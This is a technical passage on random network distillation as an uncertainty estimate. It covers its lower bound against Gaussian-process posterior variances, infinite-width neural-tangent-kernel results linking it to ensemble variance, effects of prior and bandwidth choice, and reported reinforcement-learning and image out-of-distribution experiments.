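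It is also a mistake to estimate the noise $\sigma_A^2$ from the loss at the end of training. Proposition 2 assumes that the loss settles at $\sigma_A^2$, but a frozen target has no noise, so any remaining loss comes from underfitting. This excess error can differ between inputs, and subtracting its average over the training inputs breaks the lower bound wherever the excess error is smaller than that average.

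In the model above, the training loss is $(1-a)^2$. Subtracting it from the expected imitation error leaves

$$\sigma^2\bigl(1-(1-a)^2\bigr),$$

which is below the posterior variance at every input where that variance is positive, unless $a=1$. With $a=0.5$ the result is 75% of the posterior variance, and with $a=0.3$ it is 51%. For the zero predictor the training loss equals the prior variance, so the corrected expected score is zero everywhere. The subtraction turns the most cautious predictor in the table into one that reports no uncertainty at all.

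The subtraction lowers the score at a typical training input to zero, so a test that used only familiar inputs would favour it. For exact, frozen targets, the safe choice is to set $\sigma_A^2=0$ and reduce the leftover error by training for longer or using a shallower target.

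## What random network distillation measures in very wide networks

The lower bound holds for almost any predictor, so it does not determine how large a particular predictor's imitation error will be. For random network distillation (RND) with infinitely wide networks, one can calculate the expected error exactly. It is twice the variance of a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random initialisations.

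### RND compared with the theorem's procedure

Burda and colleagues' version of RND differs in several ways from the setting of *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*. Zanger and colleagues keep some of these differences in their calculation and remove others.

| | Conservativeness theorem | RND in practice | Infinite-width calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | Average over all draws | One, with many outputs | One, with many outputs |
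| Predictor | Any function of the training values | Starts from its own random weights | Starts from its own random weights |
| Width | Any, if the targets are GPs | Finite | Infinite |
| Training | Any method | Adam on small batches | Gradient descent on all the data, in infinitely small steps |
| Data | Fixed | A stream that depends on the agent's behaviour | Fixed |

Burda and colleagues also divided the score by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the agent's returns, which are discounted sums of future scores. This keeps the rewards on a consistent scale, but one can no longer read the divided score as a variance. The calculation applies to the raw imitation error, before this division.

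In 2018, Burda and colleagues suggested that each output of the two networks acts like one member of an ensemble, and that the error estimates the ensemble's variance. Zanger and colleagues proved this for infinitely wide networks.

### How a very wide predictor learns

As noted earlier, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output at another. For a network $h$ with weights $w$, it is the inner product of the gradients at the two inputs:

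$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_w h(x)^\top\,\nabla_w h(x').$$

Training moves the weights along the gradient at every training input, in proportion to the current error there. In an infinitely wide network, the NTK is the same for every random initialisation and stays constant during training, because each weight barely moves.

Let $\Theta$ also stand for the matrix of NTK values between training inputs, and let $\theta_*$ be the vector with entries $\Theta(x_i,x_*)$. The total change in the predictor's outputs at the training inputs is then $\Theta c$ for some vector $c$, and the total change at $x_*$ is $\theta_*^\top c$ with the same $c$. Let $u_0$ be the predictor's initial function, $U$ its values at the training inputs, and $Z$ the target's values there. Full training takes the predictor from $U$ to $Z$, so $\Theta c=Z-U$. If the matrix is invertible, solving for $c$ gives

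$$h(x_*)=u_0(x_*)+a^\top(Z-U),\qquad a=\Theta^{-1}\theta_*.$$

The weights $a$ determine how much of each correction at a training input carries over to $x_*$. Zanger and colleagues derive this formula in their appendix, but the corresponding equation in their main text has a sign error. With that sign, a network that initially output 0.5 at a training input with label 2 would output −1 there after training.

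The correlation of 0.8 in the earlier example with one training point occurs in a real architecture, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. In the infinite-width limit, this network's initial outputs at two inputs of equal length have a correlation of 0.80 when the angle between the inputs is 40°. In units of the initial output variance, the NTK is 2 for each input with itself and 1.40 between the two, so $a=0.70$. A correction of 1 at the training input therefore moves the output at the test input by 0.70, whereas the best linear prediction would move it by 0.80.

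### Why the expected error is twice the ensemble variance

Subtracting the target $f$ from the trained predictor gives

$$h(x_*)-f(x_*)=\bigl[u_0(x_*)-a^\top U\bigr]-\bigl[f(x_*)-a^\top Z\bigr].$$

Both brackets have the same form. Each is the part of a random function's value at $x_*$ that remains after one predicts it from the function's values at the training inputs, using the NTK weights. If the two networks share an architecture and an initialisation scheme, both functions are draws from the same GP, whose kernel is the NNGP kernel $k$. With $K$ and $k_*$ defined as before, each bracket has mean zero and variance

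$$V(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-2a^\top k_*+a^\top K a.$$

This is the residual variance left by NTK interpolation of an NNGP function. The brackets are independent Gaussian variables, so the error is also Gaussian with mean zero, and its variance is the sum of theirs:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat\sigma^2(x_*)\bigr]=2V(x_*).$$

Now consider a network trained on real labels $y$. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, write its output at $x_*$ as a fixed mean plus a random residual. In the notation used here, the output is

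$$a^\top y+\bigl[u_0(x_*)-a^\top U\bigr].$$

The labels affect only the mean, which is the same for every ensemble member. Members differ because of the residual, so the ensemble variance is $V(x_*)$. In the 40° example, this variance is 0.37 and the expected RND error is 0.74.

In Corollary 3.2, Zanger and colleagues equate the expected RND error with the ensemble variance, without the factor of two. Their proof sketch divides by two, and Theorem 3.4 compares half the RND error with the variance of a finite ensemble. The factor doesn't change the ranking of inputs, but using the square root of the raw error as the ensemble's standard deviation would give a value about 41% too large.

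Suppose the true function were itself a random network of the same architecture, and a single network were trained on its noise-free values. This is exactly the RND setup, so the trained network's expected squared error at $x_*$ would equal the expected undivided error, $2V(x_*)$. One $V$ comes from the unpredictability of the true function and the other from the trained network's random initialization. Averaging the predictions of many trained networks would remove the second part, leaving $V(x_*)$.

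The factor is exactly two only when the predictor's initial outputs have the same distribution as the target's. Subtracting the predictor's initial function from its output throughout training removes the first bracket, so the expected error is $V$. Doubling the target's outputs gives the second bracket variance $4V$, so the expected error is $5V$. If the predictor has extra layers, as in the construction Ciosek and colleagues use to guarantee an exact solution, the two brackets come from GPs with different kernels. Their variances still add, but the sum need not be a multiple of any ensemble's variance.

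### One RND pair and an ensemble of 513 networks

A finite ensemble only estimates $V(x_*)$, and a single RND pair only estimates $2V(x_*)$. Zanger and colleagues show that half the error of an RND pair with $M$ outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of $M+1$ independently trained networks. The ensemble needs one more network because its sample variance uses an estimated mean, whereas the mean of the RND error is known to be zero.

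By this result, a single pair with 512 outputs is as precise as an ensemble of 513 networks. The result depends on the outputs being independent throughout training, which Zanger and colleagues prove by induction over the layers. The gradients of two different outputs have an inner product of zero in the limit, so training one output does not change another.

The two estimates match in distribution, but a particular RND pair and a particular ensemble will still give different values, even at infinite width. With 512 outputs and 512 networks, each estimate has a standard deviation of about 6% of its mean, so the difference between them, after halving the RND error, has a standard deviation of about 9% of that mean.

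Zanger and colleagues checked numerically how closely RND error matches ensemble variance. They drew 10 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs from a standard Gaussian in three dimensions and used two-layer networks with SiLU units, a smooth variant of ReLU. They trained 512 separate networks on labels from a simple polynomial, and one RND pair with 512 outputs on the same inputs. They trained both by gradient descent on all the data at once. As the width increased, the average squared difference between the two quantities fell sharply, and they became more strongly correlated and closer in scale.

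This test supports the calculation where it should work best, on a small fixed data set with networks that, at their widest, have far more hidden units than there are training points. It does not show how close the match would be for an agent that has collected millions of images.

### The ensemble variance lies between two posterior variances

A GP posterior uses a single kernel for both the weights $a$ that turn labels into a prediction and the remaining variance. In a wide trained network, the NTK determines the weights, while the NNGP kernel determines the spread of the initial functions. The variance of a standard ensemble is therefore not a GP posterior variance in general, as He and colleagues point out.

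One can still compare it with two such variances. Let $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{NNGP}}$ be the posterior variance of a Bayesian whose prior is the GP of random targets, and let $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{NTK}}$ be the posterior variance of a Bayesian whose prior is a GP with the NTK as its kernel. For noise-free data,

$$\sigma^2_{\mathrm{NNGP}}(x_*)\;\le\;V(x_*)\;\le\;\sigma^2_{\mathrm{NTK}}(x_*).$$

The first inequality follows from the identity behind the conservativeness theorem. The excess error comes from using the weights $a$ instead of the posterior mean's weights, $b=K^{-1}k_*$:

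$$V=\sigma^2_{\mathrm{NNGP}}+(a-b)^\top K(a-b).$$

The second inequality depends on the structure of the NTK. The gradient of a network's output has one part for the last layer's weights and another for all earlier weights. The last layer's part contributes exactly the NNGP kernel $k$, so $\Theta(x,x')=k(x,x')+\Delta(x,x')$, where $\Delta$ is the earlier layers' contribution. Since $\Delta$ is an inner product of gradients, it is also a valid kernel.

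A draw from the GP with kernel $\Theta$ is therefore the sum of two independent functions, one with kernel $k$ and one with kernel $\Delta$. The NTK weights $a$ are the best weights for predicting that sum. The expected squared error that remains is the NTK posterior variance, and it splits into one part for each function:

$$\sigma^2_{\mathrm{NTK}}=V+D.$$

Here $D$ is the residual variance from predicting the second function with the same weights $a$. It can't be negative, so the ensemble variance can't exceed the NTK posterior variance.

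He and colleagues prove both inequalities. Their result also covers covariances between test inputs, and they prove a version for noisy labels that replaces the standard ensemble with Osband and colleagues' randomised priors method.

In the 40° example, the NNGP posterior variance is 0.36, the ensemble variance is 0.37 and the NTK posterior variance is 1.03. The ensemble's predictions are therefore almost as confident as the NNGP posterior's and much more confident than the NTK posterior's.

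### RND is conservative for one Bayesian but not the other

Doubling the first inequality gives a lower bound for RND:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat\sigma^2(x_*)\bigr]=2V(x_*)\;\ge\;2\,\sigma^2_{\mathrm{NNGP}}(x_*).$$

The general theorem guarantees only that the expected error is at least this posterior variance, because it must also cover predictors without random initialization. In the 40° example, the expected error of 0.74 is the sum of the posterior variance of 0.36, an excess of about 0.01 from using the NTK weights, and 0.37 from the predictor's initial function.

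The bound is exact if the predictor trains only its last layer and keeps its own random hidden layers frozen. Its NTK is then the NNGP kernel, so $a=b$ and the expected error is exactly twice the posterior variance, or 0.72 in the example. The predictor's hidden layers are independent of the target and contain no information about it, unlike in the mistake described earlier, where the predictor copied the target's hidden layers.

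No corresponding bound holds for the NTK posterior variance. The expected RND error is $V+V$ and the NTK posterior variance is $V+D$, so the expected RND error is smaller whenever $D$ is larger than $V$.

The gap is easy to calculate before any data arrive. In a ReLU network without biases, each added layer multiplies the NNGP variance and the NTK at an input by the same factor, because half of the hidden units are active on average. The new layer's weights then add that layer's NNGP variance to the NTK, which raises the ratio of the NTK to the NNGP variance by 1. The ratio is 1 for a single layer of weights, so with $L$ layers the NTK prior variance is $L$ times the NNGP variance, whatever the variance of the weights. The expected RND error with no data is always 2 times the NNGP variance.

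RND therefore gives $2/L$ times the NTK variance, where $L$ is the number of layers of weights. This is twice the NTK variance for a linear network ($L=1$), the same for a network with one hidden layer ($L=2$), and a fifth of it for a network with ten layers of weights.

With one training point, one can calculate all four quantities from the layer-by-layer formulas that Zanger and colleagues restate. The table uses inputs of equal length, 40° apart, and gives values in units of the NNGP prior variance.

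| Layers of weights | NNGP posterior variance | Ensemble variance | Expected RND error | NTK posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 2.54 |

With two layers of weights, the expected RND error equals the NTK variance before any data arrive, but after one observation it is only 72% of the NTK posterior variance. With four layers, it is 27%. More outputs would not change this, because the expected error itself is below the posterior variance.

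The NTK prior matters in practice because the average prediction of a very wide ensemble, $a^\top y$, is exactly the posterior mean under that prior. Someone who wants an error bar for that prediction might therefore expect the posterior variance under the same prior, but RND can be well below it.

### A target that reproduces the NTK posterior

Zanger and colleagues remove this mismatch by changing the target. In the standard procedure, the initial difference between predictor and target has kernel $k+k$, but the NTK posterior requires $k+\Delta$. The predictor's initial function already contributes $k$, so the target must have kernel $\Delta$.

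The target built from the predictor's initial gradients, described earlier, has exactly this kernel at infinite width because it leaves out the last layer. The predictor then contributes variance $V$ to the error and the target contributes variance $D$, which add up to $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{NTK}}$ with no factor of two. In the 40° example with two layers of weights, the expected error rises from 0.74 to 1.03.

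He et al. used the same construction for ensembles in 2020. They added a fixed random function with kernel $\Delta$ to each network before training, which raises the ensemble variance from $V$ to $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{NTK}}$. Zanger et al. instead use that function as the target.

The modified errors can also produce samples from the posterior. Suppose the mean prediction at an input is 2.0 and the errors of three outputs there are 0.9, −1.2 and 0.3. Adding each error to the mean gives 2.9, 0.8 and 2.3, which are three independent draws from the NTK posterior in the infinite-width limit. This requires a good estimate of the mean prediction. A single trained network doesn't provide one, because its prediction also contains the residual of its own initial function.

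*Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) notes that computing the NTK posterior directly requires solving a linear system whose size grows with the number of training points or parameters, which is prohibitive at large scale. With a million training inputs, the kernel matrix has $10^{12}$ entries and takes up 8 terabytes in double precision. The modified RND avoids this matrix by training a network.

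A larger variance isn't necessarily better. He et al. compared their modified ensembles with standard ones. On a one-dimensional regression problem with 20 training points in two clusters, the standard ensembles were overconfident away from the data, while the modified ensembles matched the wider NTK posterior. To predict flight delays, they trained on the first 700,000 records of a data set ordered by date. The modified ensembles did slightly worse when the test data was similar to the training data, but their performance declined more slowly as the data shifted.

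For ensembles trained on handwritten digits and tested on a mixture of digits and letters, the modified version had over 15% lower error among predictions made with at least 60% confidence. It also had about 0.2% more errors on digits alone. In a similar test with colour photographs and house numbers, the two versions showed no clear difference in error among confident predictions. He and his colleagues conclude that there is no general way to say when the extra caution will help, because the model is always wrong to some extent. These experiments tested ensembles, so they are only indirect evidence about the modified RND.

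### Which results survive ordinary training

The exact formulas assume full training on all the data with infinitely small steps, but parts of the result hold without these assumptions. As long as the networks are wide enough to learn linearly, each gradient step changes the predictor's output at $x_*$ by a weighted sum of its current errors at the training inputs. After any number of steps, the error at $x_*$ is therefore still the initial error there minus a weighted sum of the initial errors at the training inputs, but with weights that differ from $a$.

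The expected error is therefore still twice a residual variance, and no choice of weights can bring it below twice the NNGP posterior variance. This holds for early stopping and for training on small batches chosen without regard to the errors. The match with an ensemble also holds if its members train in the same way for the same number of steps.

This argument does not cover Adam, which Burda and colleagues used. Adam rescales each weight's step according to that weight's past gradients, which depend on the target's values, so the predictor's output is no longer a linear function of the initial errors. The general theorem still applies if the training inputs are fixed, but it guarantees only one times the NNGP posterior variance.

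An exploring agent also violates the assumption of fixed data. It seeks inputs with high scores, so the training inputs depend on the random weights of both networks. Suppose an agent compares two unexplored inputs with the same error variance, visits the one with the higher score, and trains on it. If the errors are independent, the other input's score averages 36% of its expected value before the comparison when there is one output, and about 96% when there are 512 independent outputs. Zanger and colleagues leave open how the match with ensembles changes as the data change.

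At finite width, ensemble members differ in a way that RND can't detect. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) studies ensembles of wide but finite networks. Each member has a slightly different NTK, so the members would disagree after training even if they all started from the same function. The finite-width corrections to the ensemble variance shrink in proportion to one over the width, and one of them depends on the training labels.

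In the 40° example with one hidden layer, the variance of the weight $a$ across networks is roughly 0.40 divided by the width. Multiplying this by the square of the label gives its contribution to the ensemble variance. At width 100, a label of 1 adds only about 0.004 to the infinite-width variance of 0.37, but a label of 10 adds about 0.40, which more than doubles it. Labels this large could easily occur if nobody has rescaled them to match the network's initial outputs.

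RND never uses the real labels, so its error is the same in both cases. Kobayashi and colleagues proved their expansion for one hidden layer and observed the same scaling in deeper networks trained on small subsets of two image data sets. Their analysis still assumes that training is nearly linear.

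## Which Bayesian the guarantee refers to

The lower bound compares the estimate with the uncertainty of a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution of random targets. People who rely on the estimate usually want to know how far a prediction might be from the truth. The bound is informative about that error only if the true function is plausible under that prior.

### From the posterior variance to the world

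An argument that the estimate isn't overconfident about the world needs four premises.

1. The expected imitation error at an input is at least the posterior variance there. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* proves this for GP targets.
2. If the true function is a draw from the prior and its labels have no noise, the posterior variance is the expected squared error of the posterior mean. This follows from the definitions.
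3. The true function is a draw from the prior, or is at least as predictable as a typical draw.
4. The network that makes the real predictions does as well as the posterior mean.

The fourth premise is often false, but this matters little. As noted earlier, a real network that learns a draw from the prior in the same way as the predictors has an expected squared error equal to the expected imitation error. The third premise has no such substitute, because it is a claim about the world that no theorem about random networks can establish.

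The true function need not be a literal draw. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, study GP predictions of one fixed function. They measure how complex the function is, relative to the kernel, by its norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which contains the functions that one can build by adding up kernel bumps. A single bump $c\,k(x,z)$ with $k(z,z)=1$ has norm $|c|$. For noise-free labels, their Proposition 2 reduces to

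$$|f(x_*)-\mu(x_*)|\;\le\;B\,\sigma(x_*),$$

where $f$ is the true function and $B$ is an upper bound on its norm. In the example with one training point, where $\sigma=0.6$, the prediction for a function of norm 1 is off by at most 0.6, and for a function of norm 5 by at most 3. If the function lies outside the space, no finite $B$ exists and the inequality gives no protection. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Draws from most GPs have infinite norm, yet their average squared error matches the posterior variance.

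### Priors that rule out the truth

A prior can exclude the true function. Suppose the targets are random straight lines, $f(x)=w_0+w_1x$. Two noise-free points determine a line, so the posterior variance is zero everywhere after two observations. The imitation error of a predictor that fits straight lines is also zero everywhere. If the true function is $x^2$ and the training inputs are 0 and 1, the fitted line predicts 10 at $x=10$, where the true value is 100. The guarantee holds because the imitation error and the posterior variance are both zero, but the prediction is off by 90. Ciosek and colleagues acknowledge that a linear prior in one dimension behaves this way.

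An ordinary ReLU network has almost the same defect as a linear target if it has no biases. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, whatever its depth, width or weights. With one-dimensional inputs, its value at 1 therefore determines its value at every positive input, and its value at −1 determines its value at every negative input. Training points at 1 and −1 again leave no uncertainty anywhere, and a predictor of the same kind that fits both points matches the target everywhere.

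In higher dimensions, one observation determines the output for every rescaled version of the same input. Once such a predictor has fitted the target on a photograph, its imitation error is also zero on a copy ten times as bright, because both outputs grow tenfold. Zero error is correct for a Bayesian who believes that the true function is proportional to brightness. A classifier's true function almost certainly isn't, and the object may be unrecognisable in an overexposed copy. Adding biases to the target removes this exact proportionality.

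### The level depends on the initialisation scale

Multiplying a target's outputs by $c$ multiplies the posterior variance by $c^2$. It also multiplies an ideal predictor's imitation error by $c^2$, because the posterior mean is proportional to the training values. In the example with one training point, the posterior variance is 0.36 for $c=1$, 1.44 for $c=2$ and 0.09 for $c=0.5$. All three satisfy the lower bound exactly, each relative to a Bayesian with a different prior.

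The deeper the target network, the more a small change in the scale of its weights affects the level of uncertainty. For example, in a ReLU target with four layers of weights and no biases, raising the standard deviation of every weight by 20% multiplies the outputs by $1.2^4$, or about 2.1, and the posterior variance by about 4.3.

The level of the estimate also means little by default, because it doesn't depend on the units of the labels. If one team predicts the length of a part in metres and another uses the same labels in millimetres, the second team's squared errors are a million times as large, but both teams get the same uncertainty estimate from the same random targets. The estimate can therefore be read as a variance only after the targets are scaled to match the labels. A common factor $c^2$ doesn't change how the estimate ranks inputs.

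### Surprising labels don't raise the estimate

Labels can show that the prior is wrong, but the procedure doesn't use them. For example, under a prior with the squared exponential kernel from earlier, the function's values at inputs 0 and 0.1 typically differ by about 0.1. If the noise-free labels at those inputs are 0 and 5, they differ by 50 times that amount.

The posterior variance at $x=1$ is 0.23, the same as it would be for labels of 0 and 0.05. The posterior mean there is about 32 because the steep rise between the two points carries over to nearby inputs. The Bayesian assigns this extreme prediction a standard deviation of only 0.48.

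One remedy is to fit the prior's scale to the labels. Under a zero-mean GP with kernel $c^2k$, $N$ noise-free labels are most probable when $c^2 = y^\top K^{-1}y/N$. This value is about 1,256 for these two labels, whereas it would be about 1 if the prior matched them well. Multiplying the variance by this factor raises the standard deviation at $x=1$ to about 17. The prediction stays at 32 because scaling the kernel doesn't change the correlations between the function's values.

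Users can also compare the uncertainty estimates with squared prediction errors on held-out labels. If the errors average four times the estimates, then they are too low by a factor of four on similar inputs. Whether the same correction holds far from the data again depends on the prior, and there are no labels there to check it.

### When the kernel is wrong

The literature on Gaussian processes (GPs) shows that posterior intervals can fail badly when the prior is poorly suited to the true function. This matters here because an ideal imitation error equals a GP posterior variance.

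Fiedler and colleagues tested a bound several posterior standard deviations wide, derived for noisy labels. They generated 50 functions and drew 10,000 training sets of 50 noisy points for each. A bound with failure rate $\delta$ should miss part of the function in at most a fraction $\delta$ of the training sets. When the true functions had a length-scale of 0.2 and the model used 0.5, which is too smooth, the bound failed too often for 2 of the 50 functions at $\delta=0.1$ and for 13 at $\delta=0.0001$. When the two length-scales were swapped, so that the model's prior favored rougher functions than the true ones, the bound never failed.

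The same wrong length-scale caused no excess failures when the researchers built the test functions from sums of kernel bumps, as is standard. A test on functions generated this way can therefore miss the problem.

Contrary to their Proposition 4, the bound may not stay valid without changes when the assumed length-scale is too short, because a smooth function's norm can grow when measured with a shorter length-scale. In $d$ dimensions, the bound $B$ on the norm may have to increase by a factor of up to $(\tilde\gamma/\gamma)^{d/2}$, where $\tilde\gamma$ is the true length-scale and $\gamma$ the assumed one. If these are 0.5 and 0.2, the factor is at most 1.6 in one dimension but could reach about $10^{20}$ in a hundred. Rough priors are still the safer choice, though they give higher uncertainty between data points.

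Fitting the length-scale to the labels does not reliably fix this. Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, study a close relative of the squared exponential prior whose length-scale is set by maximum marginal likelihood, the standard fitting method. They prove that for a large class of functions, whose series coefficients shrink at a steady polynomial rate, the probability that the posterior's credible set contains the true function tends to zero as data accumulate.

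They also ran a regression simulation 100 times at each sample size, using the squared exponential kernel itself. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value.

| Input | 100 points | 500 points | 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% | 69% | 57% |
| 0.3188 (the function's peak) | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 98% | 92% | 97% |

As data were added, the intervals narrowed faster than the predictions improved. The fitted prior was too smooth, which flattened the peak. Widening the intervals by a factor of $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of points, raised coverage at the peak to between 96% and 100%, but at 100 points the average interval width grew from 0.40 to 1.82. Zanger and colleagues' analysis implies a doubled variance for very wide RND networks, which would widen an interval by only 41%.

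The result is different when the true function suits the prior. Hadji and Szabó prove that intervals from a squared exponential kernel, widened by a constant factor, are reliable for analytic functions, which are extremely smooth. ReLU networks give rougher priors, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

Fiedler and colleagues also derive a bound that holds when the assumed kernel is wrong, provided the user knows how far it can be from the true one. Unlike the posterior variance, this bound grows with the size of the labels. It also stays above zero where the posterior variance is zero, which avoids the linear prior's false certainty. It covered every function in every repetition of the failed test, but its average width was about 95, compared with about four posterior standard deviations for the ordinary bound.

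### Low scores inside a gap

Random network distillation (RND) can give low scores where its users expect high ones. In *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained RND on points around a circle. Scores inside the circle, far from any training point, overlapped with scores on the circle itself. They call this overgeneralisation, meaning that the predictor extrapolates the target correctly into a region without data.

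Their analysis treats the target as a GP and the predictor as a very wide network whose initial output is zero. As the number of outputs grows, the score approaches the residual variance described in the previous section, except that the target can now have any kernel. The score therefore depends on both that kernel and the predictor's neural tangent kernel (NTK).

To explain the collapse, Jeong and colleagues split the errors at the training inputs into the eigenvectors of the NTK matrix. These are patterns of values across the training inputs, and the predictor learns those with large eigenvalues easily. If training includes a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the size of the fitted function, the expected squared error along eigenvector $u_i$, with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, is

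$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_i+\lambda}\right)^2 u_i^\top K_t\,u_i$$

for each output, where $K_t$ is the target's covariance matrix at the training inputs. The first factor is the share that the predictor fails to learn, and the second is how much the target varies in that pattern.

Suppose $\lambda=0.1$ and there are two patterns, an easy one with eigenvalue 10 and a hard one with eigenvalue 0.1. The first factor is about 0.0001 for the easy pattern and 0.25 for the hard one. A target with variance 9.99 in the easy pattern and 0.01 in the hard one leaves a total error of about 0.0035, compared with about 1.25 for a target with variance 5 in each. Random networks tend to put most of their variation into patterns that similar networks learn easily, so fitting them leaves little error.

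This formula applies only at the training inputs and assumes a penalty that standard RND does not have. Without the penalty, the fully trained predictor in this model has no error at those inputs in any pattern. The formula therefore serves only as an analogy in the gap, where the residual variance itself gives the score.

### A collapsed score respects the bound

In this model, a low score in the gap can't be a counterexample to conservativeness. If the expected score at the centre of the circle is 0.01, the lower bound implies that the posterior variance there under the same target prior is at most 0.01, so a Bayesian with that prior would also be nearly certain.

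Suppose the target has the kernel $\exp(-|x-x'|^2/2\alpha^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the bandwidth, and the training data cover the whole unit circle. By symmetry, the best guess of the target's value at the centre depends only on its average around the circle. The posterior variance there is $1-1/I_0(1/\alpha^2)$, where $I_0$ is a modified Bessel function.

| Bandwidth $\alpha$ | Posterior variance at the centre |
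|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |

Every row has the same data and a prior variance of 1. With a bandwidth of 2, the function changes so slowly that its values on the circle almost determine its value at the centre. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the values on the circle give very little information about the centre. An ideal imitation error would match each row, and the theorem doesn't determine which row describes the world.

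### Choosing the bandwidth

Jeong and colleagues address this by choosing the target's kernel explicitly. They replace the random network with random Fourier features, so each output is a single cosine, $\sqrt2\cos(\omega^\top x+b)$, with a random frequency $\omega$ and phase $b$. The spread of the frequencies sets the bandwidth, and a smaller bandwidth makes the target harder to extrapolate. Four kernel families with the same bandwidth parameter gave similar scores, so the kernel's shape seems to matter little.

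As in the earlier cosine example, a predictor that learned to recover the frequencies could have an error below the GP posterior variance.

In a check on 150 points forming two interlocking crescents, the correlation between the score and the predicted residual variance rose from about 0.65 with 4 outputs to 0.97 with 64 and 0.993 with 256. The paper defines this score using the idealised kernel predictor, so the check is better evidence for averaging over outputs than for treating the trained network as that predictor.

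The new targets also improved reinforcement learning. The table gives average normalised scores on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour for offline training. ReBRAC doesn't use RND, and distributional RND is Yang and colleagues' method.

| Method | Locomotion (18 data sets) | Maze navigation (6 data sets) |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 82.5 | 61.0 |
| Distributional RND | 85.9 | 76.0 |
| RND with Fourier targets | 87.8 | 76.6 |
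| ReBRAC | 81.4 | 76.9 |

For each locomotion data set, Jeong and colleagues chose the best of three bandwidths and five penalty strengths, and took the scores of the other methods from earlier papers. Some of the gain may come from this tuning. In online exploration, only their agent reached 80% success at pushing an object with a simulated robot arm within the training budget.

High returns don't show that a prior is realistic. In the mazes, the selected bandwidth was 0.001 for three of the six data sets. At that setting, the prior's values at inputs only 0.004 apart have a correlation of about 0.0003, so holding this prior means believing that almost nothing generalises. Such a target can still work well as a penalty for unfamiliar actions, even if it doesn't describe anyone's beliefs about the task.

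If the bandwidth is too small, irrelevant noise can also make a familiar state look new. Suppose an observation includes ten random numbers, irrelevant to the task, with standard deviation 0.1. By the paper's formula, two observations of the same state have an average target correlation of about 0.91 with a bandwidth of 1, but only 0.004 with a bandwidth of 0.1. An exploring agent could then keep returning to a state it knows well. Jeong and colleagues suggest a separate, larger bandwidth for irrelevant inputs, but this requires knowing which inputs are irrelevant.

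### Is a random network a reasonable prior?

One defence of the random-network prior is that its user has already accepted similar assumptions. Anyone who trusts a trained network between the data points believes that the true function there roughly resembles the functions its architecture tends to produce. If the target has the same architecture, the uncertainty estimate relies on the same belief. In the circle example, a user who rejects a low score at the centre also has reason to distrust the network's prediction there.

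The defence is weaker than it looks. People usually choose an architecture because it does well on test data after training, which is little evidence of how it behaves before training. The architecture also doesn't fix the units of the labels. And a user may not know what the architecture implies, as with the ReLU network whose output must double when its input doubles.

Gelada and Buckman make a broader objection in a blog post about Bayesian neural networks, which place a prior on a network's weights. They call a prior "generalization-agnostic" if it gives similar probability to the true function and to functions that fit the training data but are wrong elsewhere. Data can't reduce uncertainty at new inputs under such a prior, because both kinds of function fit the data equally well. They suspect, though they call this speculation, that simple Gaussian priors on weights are generalization-agnostic,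 because large networks can fit corrupted labels after only small changes to their weights, and a Gaussian prior gives nearby weights similar probability.

The speculation is wrong for very wide networks. The total probability of all functions that agree with the data matters, not the probability of individual weight settings. In the 40° example with a wide ReLU network, one observation reduces the variance at the other input from 1 to 0.36, which could not happen under a fully agnostic prior. Such a prior would make the uncertainty estimate too high to be useful. Overconfidence comes from priors that assume too much, such as the linear one.

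This reply does not answer Gelada and Buckman's more general argument that the quality of Bayesian uncertainty depends entirely on the prior. They ask its defenders, "what evidence are you providing that your priors are any good?" The reduction from 1 to 0.36 follows from the architecture alone, so it would be the same even if the true values at the two inputs were unrelated.

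## What the experiments test and what they leave untested

Most published experiments with imitation errors test whether unfamiliar inputs get higher scores than familiar ones. The conservativeness theorem is about how large the scores are, not their order. Dividing every score by 100 wouldn't change their order, but it would reduce a perfect predictor's expected score to 1% of the posterior variance.

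### Telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones

Ciosek and colleagues trained networks on four of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They then tested whether the imitation error could pick out images from the six withheld classes and from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They ran the method with one and with ten random targets, and compared it against deep ensembles and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to produce varied predictions.

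The experiments used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) as their measure. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two familiar images score 0.1 and 0.3 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.2 and 0.9, the unfamiliar image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. Dividing every score by a hundred would not change the AUROC.

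With one random target, the AUROC was 1.00 for the withheld classes and 0.95 for SVHN. Random targets did slightly better than ensembles when each method used one network, and about equally well when each used ten. For the ensembles and dropout, Ciosek and colleagues measured uncertainty as one minus the highest average class probability. That quantity also rises for familiar but ambiguous images, so the experiments don't compare two estimates of the same variance.

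The AUROC of 0.95 is consistent with the theorem, because under the targets' prior the true posterior variance may be lower for some images of house numbers than for some new photographs of the familiar classes.

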